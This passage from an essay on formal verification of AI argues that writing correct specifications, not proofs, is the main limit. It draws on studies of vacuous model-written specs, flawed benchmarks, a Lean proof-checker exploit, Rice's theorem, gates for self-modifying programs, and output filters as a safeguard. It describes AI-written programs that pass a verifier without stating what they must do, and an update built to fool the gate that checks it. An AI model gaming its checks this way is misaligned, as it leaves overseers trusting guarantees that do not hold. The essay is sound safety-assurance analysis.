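2. No available specification captures harm for a general-purpose model.
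3. The other obstacles will yield to better algorithms, more computing power and automated proving.
4. Specification is therefore what limits the guarantee.

### Correct proofs of the wrong claim

The first premise is true by definition, but it matters in practice only if specifications are often wrong. People have been proving programs correct for decades, and their experience provides some evidence. After working on the core of an operating system, Baumann, Beckert and colleagues already called specification "the new bottleneck" in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012).

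*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

They also had the model Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method published by other researchers. On a standard set of 164 tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what the result must be. For those programs, the verifier had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish. A second method required postconditions, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

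People write faulty specifications too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. CLEVER's creators had written the specifications by hand in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The audit judged 80 of the specifications wrong, and the creators accepted all of these findings. Another 13 tasks had descriptions that allowed a second reasonable reading.

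The pattern is different in larger systems. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search of more than eight months for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports vulnerabilities in verified cryptographic libraries. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. The table shows where the faults were.

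| Study | Specification or proof | Verification tools or runtime | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Kobeissi | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| kirancodes.me | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a minority of these faults were in the specifications, but those can be serious. In one cryptographic library, the specification contained a wrong constant, so code that matched it would have been wrong. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, and 105 million attempts to crash lean-zip exposed no memory faults in its verified code.

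Most of the faults were in unverified code next to the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues trace all 11 that they found there to developers' mistaken assumptions about that code. One system's developers, for example, assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If such assumptions count as part of the specification, 13 of the 16 bugs were specification errors. A language model's surroundings include the people who read its answers, and nobody can state assumptions about people as exactly as assumptions about a computer network.

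The second premise is also sound if it means only that nobody has a specification of harm for a general-purpose model. Young tries to prove the stronger claim that nobody could have one, but the proof fails, and people already write adequate rules for products with a narrow purpose.

### What AI systems can now prove

Optimism about the other obstacles rests largely on how quickly AI systems have learned to write computer-checked proofs. In December 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a well-known problem in topology, and the proof checker Lean accepted its central theorem. The disproof relies on a space that has the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof covers one such space,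 while the accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many. Even in pure mathematics, readers need to check exactly which statement was proved in Lean.

Anthropic has written a complete, 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then presented a bogus proof of the same theorem, only a few lines long, that Lean also marked as correct. The bogus proof exploited a bug that made two ways of evaluating the same text give different results. The bug was outside Lean's core checker, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included its reliance on the compiler. The Lean team fixed the bug within five days.

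AI systems have improved just as fast at proving programs correct. When CLEVER appeared in 2025, the best system completed one of its 161 tasks from start to finish. Sosso and colleagues, using newer AI agents and the same criterion, completed up to 59. Faulty specifications accounted for much of the remaining shortfall. On tasks where the specification and other starting materials were sound, the best agents succeeded up to 96% of the time. The bottleneck on this benchmark moved from proof to specification in about a year, which is probably the best single piece of evidence that specification is the main obstacle.

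### Short statements and billions of weights

It's less clear that this progress will carry over to large neural networks. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A theorem about a network has to include the network's weights. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, take up 16 gigabytes. At 50 characters a line, Anthropic's proof would take up about 0.65 gigabytes, so stating a theorem about the model would take about 25 times as much space as proving Fermat's.

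Length would matter less if the weights followed a known pattern. Take a network with 50 inputs between −1 and 1 that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x

for each input x and adds up the results. The claim is that the output never exceeds 0.1. Even the best straight-line bounds leave a gap of 0.5 for each input whose sign is undecided. Branch and bound would therefore have to split on all 50 inputs, which gives 2⁵⁰ pieces, or about 10¹⁵. But ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so every term is zero and the claim needs only a one-line proof.

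An AI prover could be very useful if trained networks contain patterns like this that nobody has noticed. When AI agents write a program such as lean-zip, they can choose a design with the proof in mind and record why each step works. Training, however, adjusts weights only to reduce error on the training data, so there may be no reason for a network to meet a specification much simpler than the full list of its weights.

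The NP-completeness result for ReLU networks points to a more basic limit. A single input is enough to show that a specification is false, but if NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed, some true claims about ReLU networks have no short proof in any efficiently checkable proof system. A better prover can find a proof sooner, but it can't make the shortest proof shorter.

That is a worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Verifiers have already proved a few claims about a network with 138 million parameters, and a coding agent wrote the runner-up in the 2026 competition. But nobody has shown that the methods behind the new mathematical results help with networks the size of a language model. Unlike Fermat's theorem, a theorem about a network also needs a new proof after each update, because the update changes the weights that the theorem describes.

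### Rice's theorem

Some researchers go further and argue that verifying an advanced AI system is impossible in principle. They rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

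The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. Suppose a method could determine, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain banned word. For any program M, we can build a second program that runs M with its output suppressed, then prints the banned word. Applying the method to the second program would determine whether M finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every M.

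A network with fixed weights is much simpler than an arbitrary program because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input and then stops. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the input is L bits long, a computer can verify the network by running it on all 2ᴸ inputs and checking each output.

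Checking every input takes 65,536 runs for the two-neuron network with 8-bit inputs. With 32-bit inputs it takes 2⁶⁴ runs, or 585 years at a billion runs per second. A language model has a finite number of possible prompts if their length is limited, but for prompts of 1,000 tokens that number has more than 5,000 digits. For one fixed network with bounded input, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, not undecidability, and it belongs under the third premise.

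Undecidability returns if nothing limits how long a system can run. An AI agent that calls a model repeatedly, writes programs and runs them can do anything a computer program can. Melo and colleagues would require every AI system to halt, for example by using a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They argue that this makes the system's other properties decidable too.

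Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to determine whether it can print the banned word, because its input may have no length limit. For example, a program could take a number n, run M for n steps, and print the word if M has finished by then. This program halts for every n, but determining whether any n makes it print the word requires determining whether M ever finishes. A counter that stops the program after a fixed number of steps does solve the problem, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input.

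### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, but argues that this becomes impossible when a system modifies itself. The paper considers a rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves that, under certain conditions, no method can determine for every program whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

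The paper's own example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. In it, "safe" means that a program finishes on every input, and the update makes every program run forever on all inputs except 0, so no updated program is safe. Anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict, without any calculation, that its successor won't be. The only thing no method can determine here is whether the current program is safe.

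*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer result about an automatic gate meant to accept every update that improves a program and reject all others. If an update can be any program, someone can write one that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. A gate that accepts only updates with a checked proof of improvement never wrongly accepts an update, but it must reject some real improvements.

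Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't allow this trick because it changes a network's parameters but not how many calculations the network performs. A gate that works by running the network needs more calculations than that, so it can't run inside the network.

Restricting the permitted updates also avoids the problem, as certifying a region of weights does. If a separate program always clips the weight on h1 in the two-neuron network to between 1 and 1.5, every version of the network meets the specification, even if its behaviour never settles. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem may not apply if a system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes, but adds that this restriction limits how much the system can improve itself.

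Moser and colleagues describe another way out. If a gate tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time each, it can find an improvement whenever one exists and never accept anything else. But "improvement" then means a better score within the time limit. In one version of their construction, a program starts out solving ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes it solve one task quickly and fail another. After five updates, it scores 5 but solves only five of the ten tasks. The gate worked as designed, so the fault lies in the specification, which counts only quick answers.

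### A perfect verifier without a definition of harm

A machine that could instantly settle any exact claim about any network, and give a counterexample whenever the claim was false, would remove the obstacle of verification. It still could not establish that a network is harmless, because nobody has an exact definition of harm for it to check.

After an update, a developer could use the machine to certify many properties of the new model. It could prove that, for every prompt of up to 10,000 tokens, the chance of an answer containing an email address from a fixed list is below one in a million. It could also prove that the new model stays close to the old one on any exactly described set of prompts, or that no trigger of a stated length makes a particular judge flag the model's answers. These guarantees would hold against attackers.

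Many of the claims would probably turn out to be false, though. Even with a perfect verifier, developers would have to find a way to train a model that passes.

The machine could also help people write better specifications. They could ask it for the prompts on which the old and new models differ most, decide which changes are bad, add a rule and repeat. Verification of the aircraft networks worked a little like this when Reluplex found violations and people had to decide whether the network or the rule was wrong. But people can read only a limited number of examples, and they may not recognise a harmful answer. For the two-neuron network, the machine could calculate that raising the weight on h1 to 1.6 lowers the minimum output to −0.6, but it couldn't determine whether that is harmful, because that depends on what the output is used for.

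### A perfect definition with today's verifiers

In the reverse case, someone has written a fast program that always determines correctly whether an answer to a given prompt is harmful, but verifiers are no better than they are today.

Existing methods could then bound the probability of real harm for one prompt and a short answer. For longer answers, sampling could bound the average failure rate. Neither result would cover every prompt an attacker might choose.

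But the developer wouldn't need a proof about the network, because the program could check every answer before the user receives it and replace any harmful one with a harmless message. Melo and colleagues propose this kind of filter, and say that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. With a perfect judge, the guarantee would cover every prompt, including an attacker's, and would still hold after any update to the weights.

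A chatbot's developer would still have to define harm even with a perfect verifier, but with a perfect definition they would already have most of what verification is supposed to provide. This supports the argument's conclusion for chatbots, though for a different reason from the third premise. Proofs about billions of weights may remain infeasible, but a developer with a good enough definition could often do without them.

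A filter can't detect harm that builds up over several answers unless it keeps a record of them. If checking each answer against the definition of harm took an hour, the filter would be too slow to use, and a proof completed before release would be far more useful. A filter also doesn't guarantee that the model remains useful, since after an update the filter could end up replacing every answer.

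Most importantly, a filter needs a harmless replacement for any harmful output it blocks. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge approves at least one output for every input. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, although a refusal can also do harm. A drone on a collision course may have no safe action left by the time a filter blocks a harmful one, so its developers need to prove in advance that it will act early enough. Engineers could already specify much of what they wanted from the aircraft networks. If the drone relied on a large network that processes camera images, its developers would need a specification of what the images show and a verifier that could handle a network of that size.
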